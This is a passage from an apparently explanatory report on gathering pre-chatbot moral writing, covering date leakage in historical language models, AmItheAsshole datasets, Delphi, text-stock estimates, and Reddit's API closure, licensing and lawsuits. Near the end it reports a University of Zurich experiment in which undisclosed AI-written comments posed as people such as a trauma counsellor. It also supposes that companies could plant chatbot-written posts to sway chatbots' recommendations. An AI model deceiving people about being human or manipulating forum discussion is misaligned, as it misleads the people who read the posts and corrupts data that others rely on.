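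*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model trained on English text from 1700 to 1913. The collection contains 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and almost 98 percent of it comes from books in Harvard's library. Librarians and editors had added newer material to the old books, so the researchers deleted ownership stamps, donors' notes, catalogue numbers, web addresses and editors' credits.

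To test the result, they took 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable the model rated each description, in bits per byte of text. Descriptions of events after 1913 needed about 30 percent more bits per byte than those of earlier events, while a modern model's figures stayed roughly flat across the whole period. They also questioned the model about 1,744 of the events, leaving out descriptions that contained a year and events that a modern model couldn't explain. The version that gave the most complete answers supplied the right year and at least one other correct detail for 6.2 percent of the events up to 1913 and for one of the 1,168 later events (0.1 percent).

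That is only limited reassurance, because the model failed on almost 94 percent of the events up to 1913. It could have read about many later events and failed on those too.

The team traced some of the leaks to their probable sources. The fact that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 leaked into one version of the model, probably from a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. Information about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 leaked into an earlier version, probably from the journal of the US House of Representatives. Both publications are series, and the catalogue may date every volume by the year the series began (1882 for *Mineral Resources* and 1789 for the journal). Forum threads have the same problem. A thread often carries the date of its opening post, but replies may continue for years, so a collector has to date each reply separately.

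Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, note that later text can also enter a corpus through modern documents with faulty dates and through new introductions or footnotes in old books. Their model's cut-off is the end of 1930, and they filtered its documents with a program that detects anachronistic phrases. Even so, an early version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936, and the released version has information about the division of Germany after the Second World War.

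They also found that the newest scanning software, which uses AI to read the page, tends to insert modern facts into old text. Conventional software doesn't do this, but it makes so many mistakes that a model learned from its output only 30 percent as efficiently as from human transcriptions, or 70 percent after simple cleaning. Scanning old letters to an advice column with AI software may therefore turn pre-chatbot text into AI-edited text.

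Books without publication dates are harder still. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese writing from before 1840. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This rule mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection contained hardly any writing from after 1644, apart from scattered material from as late as the twentieth century. When Liu gave the model trained on this collection the names of successive emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it named the next one, which began in 1851.

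Liu started again with 14,934 candidate books and kept the 5,291 that belonged to established religious canons without dating them individually. A language model classified the rest by age, using each book's title, category, length and first 160 characters. It supplied only labels, so none of its writing entered the collection. Other rules removed books that mentioned late reigns too often, single paragraphs that contained late names or dates, and duplicates, leaving 12,262 books.

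Liu first searched the new collection for the names and dates that the rules targeted and found almost nothing, which showed only that the rules had run. Liu then searched for markers that the rules had not used and found prefaces from the 1840s, editors' closing notes from 1914 and 1921, a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor, and at least four whole books that were probably too late to include. Those four books make up only 0.05 percent of the text, but Liu has no total for the other late material.

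Liu also tested the finished model on court annals that historians had compiled after the cut-off. Compared with a modern model, it needed 38 percent more bits per character for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. In a smaller model the increase was 33 percent, and it fell to 16 percent when Liu added 2.7 percent more training text, mostly later court records. The test can therefore detect a large block of late text, but none of Liu's tests on the model would have revealed the prefaces and notes. Finding leaks that are spread thinly requires searching the text itself.

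### Searching moral writing for leaks

*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) describes a check in which a language model reads every web page dated before the cut-off and looks for descriptions of later events. A collector of pre-chatbot text could do the same and also search for words such as "ChatGPT" in ordinary use.

This works less well for moral writing than for news. A reply about a father's house and a brother's lost job may not mention any public event, so nothing in it would show whether it was written in 2016 or 2025. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their test could miss social values from after 1913, and that kind of leak would do the most harm to moral data.

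A collector can find out how much the search misses by running it on pages she knows are from 2023 or later and counting how many it flags. If it flags one in ten, her collection contains about ten late pages for every one the search finds there. Liu's audit suggests that she should keep some search terms out of the cleaning and use them only for this count.

### One million pages under three rules

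The numbers in this example are illustrative. In December 2026 a collector gathers the addresses of a million live pages of personal advice and argument, and she sets the cut-off at ChatGPT's release. By then, 500,000 of the addresses existed. The text on 200,000 of those pages has not changed since, and somebody has edited it or added replies on the other 300,000. Of the full million pages, 12 percent have a date field. An archive captured 60 percent of the older addresses before the cut-off.

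| Rule | Pages kept | Pages with later text | Share with later text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page's date field gives a day before the cut-off | 45,000 | 21,000 | 47% |
| An archive captured the address before the cut-off, and the text comes from the live page | 300,000 | 180,000 | 60% |
| An archive captured the address before the cut-off, and the text comes from that capture | 300,000 | 6,000 | 2% |

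The date-field rule keeps 24,000 unchanged pages. It also keeps 18,000 changed pages, assuming half of all changed pages with a date field still show their original date. Finally, it keeps 3,000 newer pages, assuming 5 percent of all newer pages with a date field show a false early date.

Requiring a capture of the address raises the share of late text, although it looks like a stricter test. It removes all the newer pages but admits every page that changed after an archive captured it, including pages that a check of the date field would have excluded. Taking the text from the capture removes nearly all of this late text without losing a page. The remaining 2 percent are pages where the archive's display included comments from a later capture, and reading only the main file would remove most of those too.

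Only the last rule meets the 6.7 percent limit. If she also required a timestamped hash, and one capture in a thousand had one, she would have 300 pages left. None of these rules removes template letters or GPT-3 posts from before the cut-off, so she would need to search for those separately.

The last rule also excludes the 200,000 older pages that no archive captured in time. Many of them will date from shortly before the cut-off, because crawlers had only two weeks to find a reply posted in the middle of November 2022. The collection will therefore thin out before its official end. Similarly, Liu's model has a nominal cut-off of 1840, but its coverage ends nearer 1820 because the court chronicles of the next reign weren't compiled until 1856.

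## Taking stock of the moral writing that exists from before 2022

A full record of a moral judgment would contain the verdict, the reasons for it, and a measure of how many people disagreed. Few kinds of writing contain all three, and every kind leaves some people out. The sizes in this table are order-of-magnitude estimates for digital material.

| Kind | What it records | Rough amount | Whose voices it leaves out |
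|---|---|---|---|
| Forum dilemmas | Verdicts, reasons and the split among replies | Over 7 million verdicts on one forum by April 2020 | The other party to each quarrel; people who don't use such forums |
| Argument forums | Reasons on both sides, sometimes a change of mind | Millions of comments | People who dislike debating with strangers |
| Advice columns | One verdict with reasons | Tens of thousands of letters | Readers who disagreed; writers whose letters the editor rejected |
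| Sermons | Rules and reasons, rarely dissent | Hundreds of thousands | Congregations; people outside organized religion |
| Parliamentary debates | Reasons on both sides, often a recorded vote | Billions of words | Nearly everyone outside parliament |
| Court opinions | A ruling, detailed reasons, sometimes a dissent | Millions of rulings | Everyone except judges |
| Philosophy | Long arguments and replies to objections | Tens of thousands of books and articles | People without academic training |
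| Opinion surveys | Verdicts and a measured level of disagreement | Millions of answers | People in countries that pollsters rarely visit |

The largest collections contain the least everyday moral judgment. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026), which has about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text, includes more than 407 billion tokens of government, legal and financial documents. It lists each document's year, so a collector can filter by date. But a judge ruling on the father's will would ask whether it was valid, and it could be valid even if the daughter wronged her brother by keeping the money.

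Surveys and forums complement each other. A survey with a representative sample can show what share of a country thinks grown children must look after their parents, but not why they think so. Forum replies give reasons, but only from people who chose to answer.

### Five verdicts on a quarrel

On r/AmItheAsshole, a section of the discussion site Reddit, people describe a conflict in their own lives and ask strangers whether they are in the wrong. The woman with the house could have posted there under a title starting with "WIBTA", for "would I be the asshole". People who reply use one of five labels:

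- **YTA** (you're the asshole): she would be in the wrong.
- **NTA** (not the asshole): she would not be, and somebody else is.
- **ESH** (everyone sucks here): she and her brother are both in the wrong.
- **NAH** (no assholes here): nobody is in the wrong.
- **INFO** (more information needed): the answer depends on something she left out, such as whether her father had promised her brother a share.

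After 18 hours, a program gives the post the same label as the reply readers voted highest. This official verdict hides disagreement, because a post that divided people 55 to 45 gets the same label as one everyone agreed on. A collector should count the labels in the replies instead, and keep the text of the replies for the reasons people gave.

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues gathered the main collection, 148,691 posts and 18.5 million comments from June 2013 to April 2020, for *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022). According to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026), about 15 million of the comments reply directly to a post, and over 7 million of those carry a verdict. About 59 percent of the verdicts clear the person who posted and 36 percent blame them. Nguyen and colleagues removed moderators' notices,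 very short posts and posts with few comments, which left 108,307 posts. They sorted these into 47 topics and found that most dilemmas combine at least two, such as family and money.

*Scruples*, by Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020), is a smaller collection from the same forum, with 32,766 dilemmas and 626,714 verdicts from November 2018 to April 2019. In one dilemma, the poster closed the door on an insurance salesperson who had not yet spoken, and a friend thought this was rude. All seven verdicts were NTA. *Scruples* records an NTA as a judgment that the other person was wrong, so its entry shows seven people blaming the salesperson, though some may only have meant that closing the door was fine. The dataset keeps the verdict counts for each post but not the replies, so it lacks most of the reasons people gave for their verdicts.

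Half of the dilemmas in *Scruples* have eight verdicts or fewer, which is too few to show a minority view. If 5 percent of the forum's members hold a view, there is a 66 percent chance (0.95⁸) that none of eight repliers will express it. With 50 repliers, the chance falls to 8 percent. But Chen and colleagues found that only 9,998 of 102,998 posts had at least 50 verdicts that blamed or cleared the poster.

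Both collections end before June 2020, the strictest of the three cut-offs compared earlier. Posters often edit their stories after reading the replies, so Lourie and colleagues took the original wording from a comment where one of the forum's bots had saved it, and they discarded posts without a saved copy. Like an archived capture of a web page, the comment preserves the text as it was before later edits.

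### How forum posts became training data

In 2021 researchers used material of this kind to train Delphi, a prototype that took a one-line description of an action and returned a judgment such as "rude" or "understandable". The forum's posts were changed in several ways before training.

*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday social rules, took about 30,000 titles from the forum, cut the opening "AITA for" and put the rest in the present tense. It used paid online workers' judgments of these shortened situations instead of the forum's verdicts. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) combined this dataset with others that paid workers had labelled to make Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million examples for training Delphi. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) explains that this training taught Delphi to handle open questions, yes-or-no questions and comparisons between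 two actions.

Delphi therefore learned about the forum's quarrels mostly from the judgments of people outside the forum, who had seen only a phrase describing each one. The post about the inheritance would have become something like "selling the house my father left me", with no mention of the brother's job or the father's illness. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested current models on samples in which the average Norm Bank situation was 57 characters long and the average forum post was 2,158.

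*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objected that many of the judgments weren't moral ones. Delphi's answer that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad" is medical advice, and its answer that a Mormon shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. The paper also doubted that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. This second objection is harder to answer, and it applies to everything in the table above. For example, forums contain only the disputes that people chose to post, and courts hear only the cases that somebody could afford to bring.

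Today's chatbots learn from the forum more directly because their developers train them on large amounts of Reddit, including whole threads from r/AmItheAsshole, as Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) note in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. Training on whole threads keeps the reasons people give for their judgments, but it complicates testing.

### How much text there is, and how little of it is moral

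The usual estimate of all human text online comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The paper puts Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, which gives about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number gives a central estimate of 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. A second method, based on how much internet users write, gives 3,100 trillion for the whole web, including pages that search engines don't reach.

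To estimate how much text is available for training, Villalobos and colleagues reduce the figure for the indexed web because only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use, then raise it because a model can train on the same text several times. The result is an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which they expect developers to be using in full between 2026 and 2032. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) cites this work for the claim that public text is close to exhaustion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites it in reporting that web text grows by about 3 percent a year while the computing power used for training quadruples.

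The adjustment for repetition makes no sense in an inventory of moral judgments. A model may learn more from reading the stranger's reply four times, but the reply is still one person's opinion. A collector needs to count separate judgments, preferably from separate people.

Villalobos and colleagues don't estimate how much of the total is moral writing, but we can make a rough calculation for r/AmItheAsshole. Posts in Nguyen and colleagues' filtered collection average around 400 words. Assuming comments average 50 words, the posts and their nearly 9 million comments come to about 490 million words, or 610 million tokens. That is roughly a millionth of the indexed web. *Institutional Books 1.0* (2025) reports far more text from a single library, 248 to 311 billion tokens in about a million scanned volumes from Harvard, though most of those books aren't about right and wrong.

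Moral writing is a small part of the total because most writing has other purposes. People write product descriptions, manuals and match reports, and they usually settle family disputes by talking. The coverage is also uneven across languages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, although China has about a sixth of the world's people. Researchers' choices can narrow the coverage further. When Chen and colleagues picked dilemmas for an experiment, they left out death, race and sex because participants might find these topics distressing. Anyone who reuses their selection as a general test of moral judgment will miss some of the hardest cases.

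Nobody can write any more pre-chatbot text, but the part that a collector can use may still grow as libraries scan more books and families find boxes of letters. It can also shrink. Villalobos and colleagues cite estimates that between 2 and 16 percent of web links stop working each year. If pages disappear at those rates, between 8 and 50 percent of the pages that were online when ChatGPT came out have gone in the four years since, and anything that no archive or researcher copied is lost for good.

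### What shaped this writing before chatbots did

People often call pre-chatbot text uncontaminated, which is accurate in the sense that almost none of it came from an AI system. But several other influences had already shaped the text, so it does not show what people in general thought.

Some of the stories on r/AmItheAsshole are probably invented, since readers can't verify them and dramatic stories attract more readers than dull ones. Lourie and colleagues filtered out deleted posts, moderators' posts and very short ones, but filters of that kind can't detect lies. Invented stories do limited harm to moral data, because people who believe them still give sincere verdicts and reasons, but they distort the picture of which dilemmas people really face. Trolls who reply are a worse problem, because a joke verdict looks the same as a sincere one.

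Voting adds another distortion. Reddit usually shows high-scoring replies first, so more people see them and vote for them. Chen and colleagues found the votes so heavily skewed towards the majority that they counted comments instead.

Comments aren't independent of each other either, because people can read earlier replies before they write their own. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, 2,159 people each judged two dilemmas from the forum, saw some information and then judged again. Some were told only what share of the forum's verdicts agreed with theirs. In this group, 15.9 percent of the judgments weakened, meaning that the person switched sides or became less confident, compared with 5.3 percent in a group that saw nothing about other people's views. Among those who learned they were in the minority, the figure was 27.3 percent. A commenter who sees forty replies calling the sister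 greedy is in a similar position, and may soften her own reply or not post it. A collection of forum replies therefore probably understates minority views, even with no AI involved.

The people who reply are also a narrow group of Reddit users who write in English and enjoy judging strangers. Pollsters correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but that requires knowing who answered. Few commenters state their age or sex, so Russo and colleagues had to infer such details from the other forums where each person had posted. The judgments may also depend on who is asking. Chen and colleagues cite research in which male and older posters were more likely to be blamed, which could reflect what they post about or prejudice among commenters.

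A date filter removes none of these older distortions, but they vary by source, so a collector can look for them by comparing sources. An advice column has an editor and no votes, and a survey with a proper sample has neither trolls nor early replies to copy. If answers from the forum, the column and the survey all favour the carer, the forum's habits are unlikely to be the whole explanation. AI text is harder to detect this way because the same few chatbots can skew every source in the same direction.

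### Test questions that are either familiar or suspect

Pre-chatbot text is a flawed source of test questions because the models were probably trained on it. If the thread about the house was in a model's training data, the model may repeat the forum's verdict from memory, and its score will be poor evidence of how it would judge a new case. Researchers therefore choose newer posts, which AI may have written or edited. Pew Research Center found signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of the webpages it sampled in July 2026.

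Russo and colleagues gathered 22,451 posts from r/AmItheAsshole from July to December 2024, after the training cut-off of the GPT models they tested. As a further precaution, they had GPT-4o-mini retell every post in neutral language, asked it three times whether the retelling came from the forum, and kept only the 7.2 percent it never recognized. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts. In describing their data collection, they don't mention checking for AI-written posts or replies.

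Even for the best single models, the share of answers that called an action acceptable differed from the share of people who did by an average of 25 percentage points. Chatbot replies mixed into the human data would probably make this gap look smaller than it is. If a tenth of the replies came from chatbots that approved as often as the tested model, the gap between the model and actual people would be about 28 points (25 divided by 0.9).

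The forum's members judged the original posts, but the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings of them. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had another model rewrite 2,939 posts from the first three months of 2025, again chosen to reduce overlap with training data. Small changes, such as removing a sentence or altering a trivial detail, changed 7.5 percent of the tested models' verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view, with the conflict left intact, changed 24.3 percent. Some of the gap that Russo and colleagues measured could therefore come from the rewriting.

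Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's own results depend less on who wrote the posts, since the study compares each model with itself and doesn't need the forum's verdicts. As a precaution against AI text, they did not test the model that rewrote the posts, because models may favour their own writing.

A thread from early 2025 may also be in the training text of any model trained since, so the next study will need later posts, from a period when more people write with AI.

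One partial remedy is to test a model on both old and new posts. Memorization raises its score on the old ones, and AI contamination tends to raise its score on the new ones. If the model agrees with 85 percent of the verdicts from 2019 and 75 percent of those from 2025, and the dilemmas are equally hard, 75 percent is the better estimate of its agreement with people, though it may still be too high. Equal scores wouldn't rule out either effect, since the two could be the same size.

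A better test would use old writing that never went online, such as an advice columnist's unpublished letters and replies from 2015. They were written without chatbots and are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The researchers would have to keep them private and use a system whose operator doesn't store the questions, because otherwise the letters could be used to train later models.

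## Getting access to forum archives of everyday moral discussion

A few companies own the sites that hold much of the everyday moral argument people wrote online, and since 2023 they have made it much harder to copy. By then, volunteers and archives had already copied most of the text written before chatbots. Collectors can therefore usually find the replies they want, but it is harder to know whether they may use them and what they owe to people who have since deleted theirs.

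### How the forums closed

Until 2023 anyone could collect posts in bulk through Reddit's API, an interface that lets one program request data from another. Pushshift, a service started by the programmer Jason Baumgartner, saved posts and comments soon after people wrote them and gave researchers searchable copies. By April 2019 it held 5.6 billion comments.

Reddit announced in April 2023 that it would charge heavy users of its API, and later set the price at 24 cents per 1,000 requests. Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, made about 7 billion requests a month, which would have cost about $20 million a year. Its developer shut it down, and thousands of forums went private in protest.

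Collecting moral dilemmas through Reddit's API costs little. One request can return up to 100 comments, so the 18.5 million comments that Nguyen and colleagues gathered from r/AmItheAsshole would cost as little as $44. The main obstacles are that Reddit's terms forbid training a model on posts without the rightsholders' permission, and that the API lists only about the latest 1,000 posts in a forum. Researchers could find older threads, such as one from 2015, through Pushshift's index until Reddit cut Pushshift off in May 2023. Reddit later restored access for moderators only.

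Reddit then began to sell access to the data it had restricted. In February 2024 it told prospective investors that it had signed data licences worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Google's was reportedly worth $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed one that May. In mid-2024 Reddit also changed its robots.txt, the file that lists which pages crawlers may visit, to disallow nearly all crawlers whose owners had no agreement with it.

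In August 2025 Reddit said it would let the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine save only its homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the Archive and because the Archive kept posts that users had deleted. Researchers can still use existing captures to date older threads, but the Archive won't capture new ones.

Stack Exchange, the company behind Stack Overflow, also runs question-and-answer sites about parenting, work and personal relationships. Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence, which lets anyone reuse their answers if they give credit and keep the same licence terms. The company nevertheless stopped releasing its regular copies of the whole network in June 2023, and resumed after users protested. In 2024 it moved the downloads from the Internet Archive to its own site, where users must state that they won't use them to train a language model.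 The same year, it signed licences with Google and OpenAI, and suspended some users who deleted or defaced their answers in protest.

Other sites were restricting access too. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, examined 14,000 web domains behind common training collections. One was C4, a widely used collection made from a 2019 web crawl. Within a year, sites that supplied at least 5 percent of C4's text had barred AI crawlers through their robots.txt rules. Among C4's most important and actively maintained sources, the figure was at least 28 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the collection.

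The blocks have since spread. In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab counted 241 news sites that blocked at least one of the Internet Archive's crawlers, most of them owned by USA Today's parent company. Local papers carry advice columns, so these blocks affect moral data as well as news.

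Hardly any of this removes existing copies. You can still download C4 and old snapshots from Common Crawl, the non-profit whose crawl C4 came from.

### Reddit's lawsuits

Reddit is suing over unlicensed copying of its posts, in one case from Google's search results and in another from Reddit's own site.

In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, whose AI search engine answers questions from web pages, and three companies that sell scraping services, SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit (2025) alleged that the three scraping companies had collected almost three billion pages of Google results containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025. It also said that it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, to catch scrapers, and that Perplexity's answers included the post's contents within hours.

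Reddit's main claim rests on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bars bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. In this case the measure is SearchGuard, which Google uses to distinguish people from programs. SerpApi replied that Reddit is "neither the owner nor the exclusive licensee" of the posts, according to MLex's *Search engine crawler SerpApi moves to dismiss Reddit's DMCA claims* (2026). It also argued that anyone can read the same search results. Perplexity said that buying scraped data breaks no law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026).

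On 31 July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer, of the federal court in Manhattan, let most of the case proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains his decision. He reasoned that a measure can control access even if it admits people and stops only programs. Reddit could sue because it had written tens of thousands of posts itself and because the law protects anyone injured, not only copyright owners. The judge also accepted that scraping could harm Reddit's reputation by defeating its delete function, which helps people speak candidly about subjects such as addiction and personal relationships.

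The judge dismissed a claim under a different part of the law, which covers tools that defeat limits on copying, because SearchGuard doesn't control what people do with a page once they have it. He also dismissed the unfair competition and unjust enrichment claims but kept the civil conspiracy claim. At this stage a judge asks only whether the allegations, if true, would support a case, so Reddit still has to prove them.

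He later ruled that the main claim against Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company, could go ahead too, according to the litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Reddit could not find AWMProxy, and the case is continuing without it.

Other judges have ruled differently. In December 2025 a judge of the same court ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not breach the anti-circumvention law (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). In July 2026 a California judge dismissed Google's own SearchGuard case against SerpApi because Google had not described the terms of its licences with copyright owners. Google filed an amended complaint, and SerpApi has again asked for dismissal, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi asks judge to end Google's scraping case over three unseen contracts*.

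Reddit's licences were decisive in its DMCA anticircumvention case. It had described agreements that restrict how Google uses its posts and require Google to protect them, and it could claim that scraping had lost it a sale to Perplexity. Internet Cases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* concludes that companies which document such terms may be better placed to sue. Licensing posts therefore makes it easier for a company to stop unlicensed scraping.

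The second case began in June 2025, when Reddit sued Anthropic, the maker of the Claude chatbot, in a California state court. Reddit said that Anthropic had breached Reddit's user agreement by using bots to copy posts for training, burdened its servers and ignored its promises to users about privacy. It also said that Anthropic had publicly claimed to obey robots.txt while disregarding it. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really about copyright, which federal law governs.

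Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to state court in an order entered on 30 March 2026. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) explains that each of the five claims required proof of something beyond copying, such as a breach of the limits on how people may access the site. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that the order decided only where the case would be heard. Rijo adds that fair use, the defence that helped AI companies in lawsuits over books, applies to copyright claims but not to contract claims.

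Anthropic has since repeated the copyright argument in the state court. *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit* (Miller, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 12 August the judge seemed receptive to Reddit's point about privacy but gave no sign of how he would rule.

For a collector, getting past a bot check is riskier than ignoring robots.txt, and accepting a site's terms creates obligations even where copyright law might permit the copying. Neither Reddit case concerns somebody who downloads a copy of old posts that others made before 2023.

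### Whether the archives should be closed

If the woman who asked a forum for advice about her father's house posted in 2015, she accepted terms that gave the site a broad licence to her words, but she can hardly have expected a company to train a chatbot on them. In Fiesler and Proferes's 2018 survey of Twitter users, few had known that researchers might use their public posts, and most thought researchers should ask first.

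Her brother has a stronger complaint, because he never agreed to any of this, and the details that make the thread useful could identify him to anyone who knows the family. People who post moral dilemmas nearly always describe someone else who, like him, isn't there to object.

These are good reasons for restricting access, but they don't justify selling it. When Google buys a licence, nobody asks or pays the woman or her brother. PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping* notes that Reddit now tells users in its privacy policy that their posts may appear in chatbots' answers, but a notice from January 2026 came too late for someone who posted in 2015.

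Reddit has a stronger argument about deletion. It says its licensees must remove posts that users delete, whereas a scraper may never learn that a post was deleted. But a company can remove a post from its files more easily than it can remove the post's influence from a model already trained on it.

Communities and platforms have their own interests. Volunteer moderators spend years building a place where people will describe a family quarrel honestly, and some members may stop doing so if they think every reply becomes training material. Reddit pays for the servers, and crawlers add to the bill. That justifies charging for heavy use, but not necessarily charging a university the same rate as a company like Google.

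Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) argues that Reddit is enforcing copyrights that belong to its users, and that Reddit's reading of the law would endanger search engines and archives. Engelmayer's ruling goes against the first point at this stage, since Reddit relied partly on posts it had written itself. The second is still a serious worry, because a rule that allows sites to admit people and exclude programs could also apply to an archive's crawler.

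Closing the archive also limits who can learn from it. Google can easily afford a licence at $60 million a year, but almost no university or small developer can. If a large company reports that its chatbot agrees with most forum verdicts, outsiders without access to the threads can't check whether the company chose easy cases or which minority views it left out.

Text that stays open is unlikely to be representative. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of online argument about family duty is on closed forums, and that half of the replies there favour the carer, compared with 30 percent on open sites. The true share is 42 percent (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 30), but a collector limited to open sites will report 30. That 12-point error is larger than the 7.2-point error in the earlier example, where 24 percent of the collected text was AI-written. A collector who leaves out every closed forum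 to avoid AI-written text may therefore get a less accurate picture of what people think than one who accepts some contamination.

The best compromise would set separate terms for the uses that Reddit's prices and rules treat alike. Protecting posters' privacy calls for limits on publishing and quoting threads, whoever holds them, but it doesn't require that only the richest companies have them.

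### Routes to the text

| Route | Cost | Legal risk | Coverage | Deletion requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing copies | Storage and labour | Unsettled, and higher for commercial use | Nearly all public posts up to the cut-off | Ignored unless the collector checks |
| Licence from the platform | Up to tens of millions of dollars a year | Lowest | Whatever the contract includes, new posts too | The contract can require removal |
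| Platform's research programme | Little or nothing | Low, within its rules | What the platform chooses to release | The rules can require removal |
| Agreement with moderators | Time and goodwill | Moderate | One community | Members can object directly |
| Donated posts | Recruitment and perhaps payment | Low for the donor's own words | Small and self-selected | Donors can withdraw |

Existing copies are the obvious source for pre-chatbot text. Volunteers still circulate Pushshift's files, which run past November 2022 and so cover the whole period before ChatGPT. The files also preserve wording that writers later changed. But the posters still hold the copyright, and the collector's legal position depends on where she works and what she is making. A 2019 European Union directive lets research organizations analyse text they can lawfully access, and a contract can't remove that right. Data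 protection law applies separately, with stricter rules for details about health or sex life.

Reddit began testing a programme for academic researchers in 2024. It suits a university team studying moral judgment, but not a company training a product. Projects that depend on it also run the risk that Reddit will change the terms, as it did for Pushshift's users.

Moderators can explain a forum's customs, tell members about a project and invite them to take part, but they don't own the posts and can't license them. Their help is most valuable when a collector wants donations. Reddit lets users download their own comments, so they could donate them with informed consent. The stranger who answered the woman could donate her own reply but not the woman's question, and the reply means little without it. Donors can alter a file before sending it, so the collector should compare donated text with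 an older copy.

Respecting users' deletions can conflict with filtering by date. Some researchers publish only post IDs and let others fetch the text from the live site, which excludes anything users have deleted. Since the live text may have changed, the collector should keep the wording of the old copy and, if the platform allows it, use the live site only to check that the post still exists.

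Removing deleted posts can also distort the verdicts. Suppose 5 percent of repliers hold an unpopular view, and 30 percent of them later delete their replies, perhaps after being insulted, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. The view then makes up 3.5 / (3.5 + 85.5), or 3.9 percent, of the remaining replies. It has lost more than a fifth of its share, so the collection would fail the earlier suggested rule that a rare reason must keep 90 percent. The collector could delete the text of the removed replies and keep only a count of their verdicts, provided the groups are large enough that nobody can work out who said what.

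For a small test set on family disputes, the best choice is probably to use existing copies of the archives, check them for posts that have since been deleted, and keep the threads private. A company training a commercial model has more reason to pay for a licence or to pay donors.

### AI posts still get in

Blocking crawlers keeps programs from copying a forum's text, but members can still paste in replies written by a chatbot.

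Over about four months ending in early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. They did not tell the members, and some of the accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI text, but the moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them afterwards. Reddit had by then restricted its API and blocked most crawlers.

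Licensing may attract such posts. If chatbots draw on Reddit for their answers, a company that wants them to recommend its product has a reason to plant comments there, and it can use a chatbot to write those comments cheaply.

Closure can also raise the AI-written share of the text that everyone else collects. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new pages are AI-written, and that forums holding 40 of the 100 close. If only 2 of those 40 pages are AI-written, the other 8 are among the 60 pages still open, and the AI-written share of the open text rises from 10 to 13.3 percent.

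Reddit has data that outsiders don't, such as when an account was created, how fast it posts and which other accounts share its connection. It is therefore in the best position to find automated accounts, though not to recognize a regular member who pastes in an AI-written reply. A buyer could ask for this data as a condition of the licence, along with an estimate of how much AI text goes undetected. Researchers without a licence would have to take Reddit's word for both.

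## Using older books and records that are purer but more dated

A collector who can't get the forum archives, or doesn't trust the newer posts in them, can use printed texts instead. The older a text is, the surer she can be that a person wrote it, but the more its morals are likely to differ from those of people today.

Using text from 2021 instead of 2024 removes nearly all the risk that it contains AI writing. This matters for books as well as web pages, since *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) reports that new book releases tripled between 2022 and 2025 as language models spread. Going back another hundred years removes almost no further risk, but it puts a century between the writer and the reader. Nobody needs a book from before about 2019 for purity alone. People who use much older text mostly do so because its copyright has expired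 or because they want to study the past.

### The market for books printed before 2022

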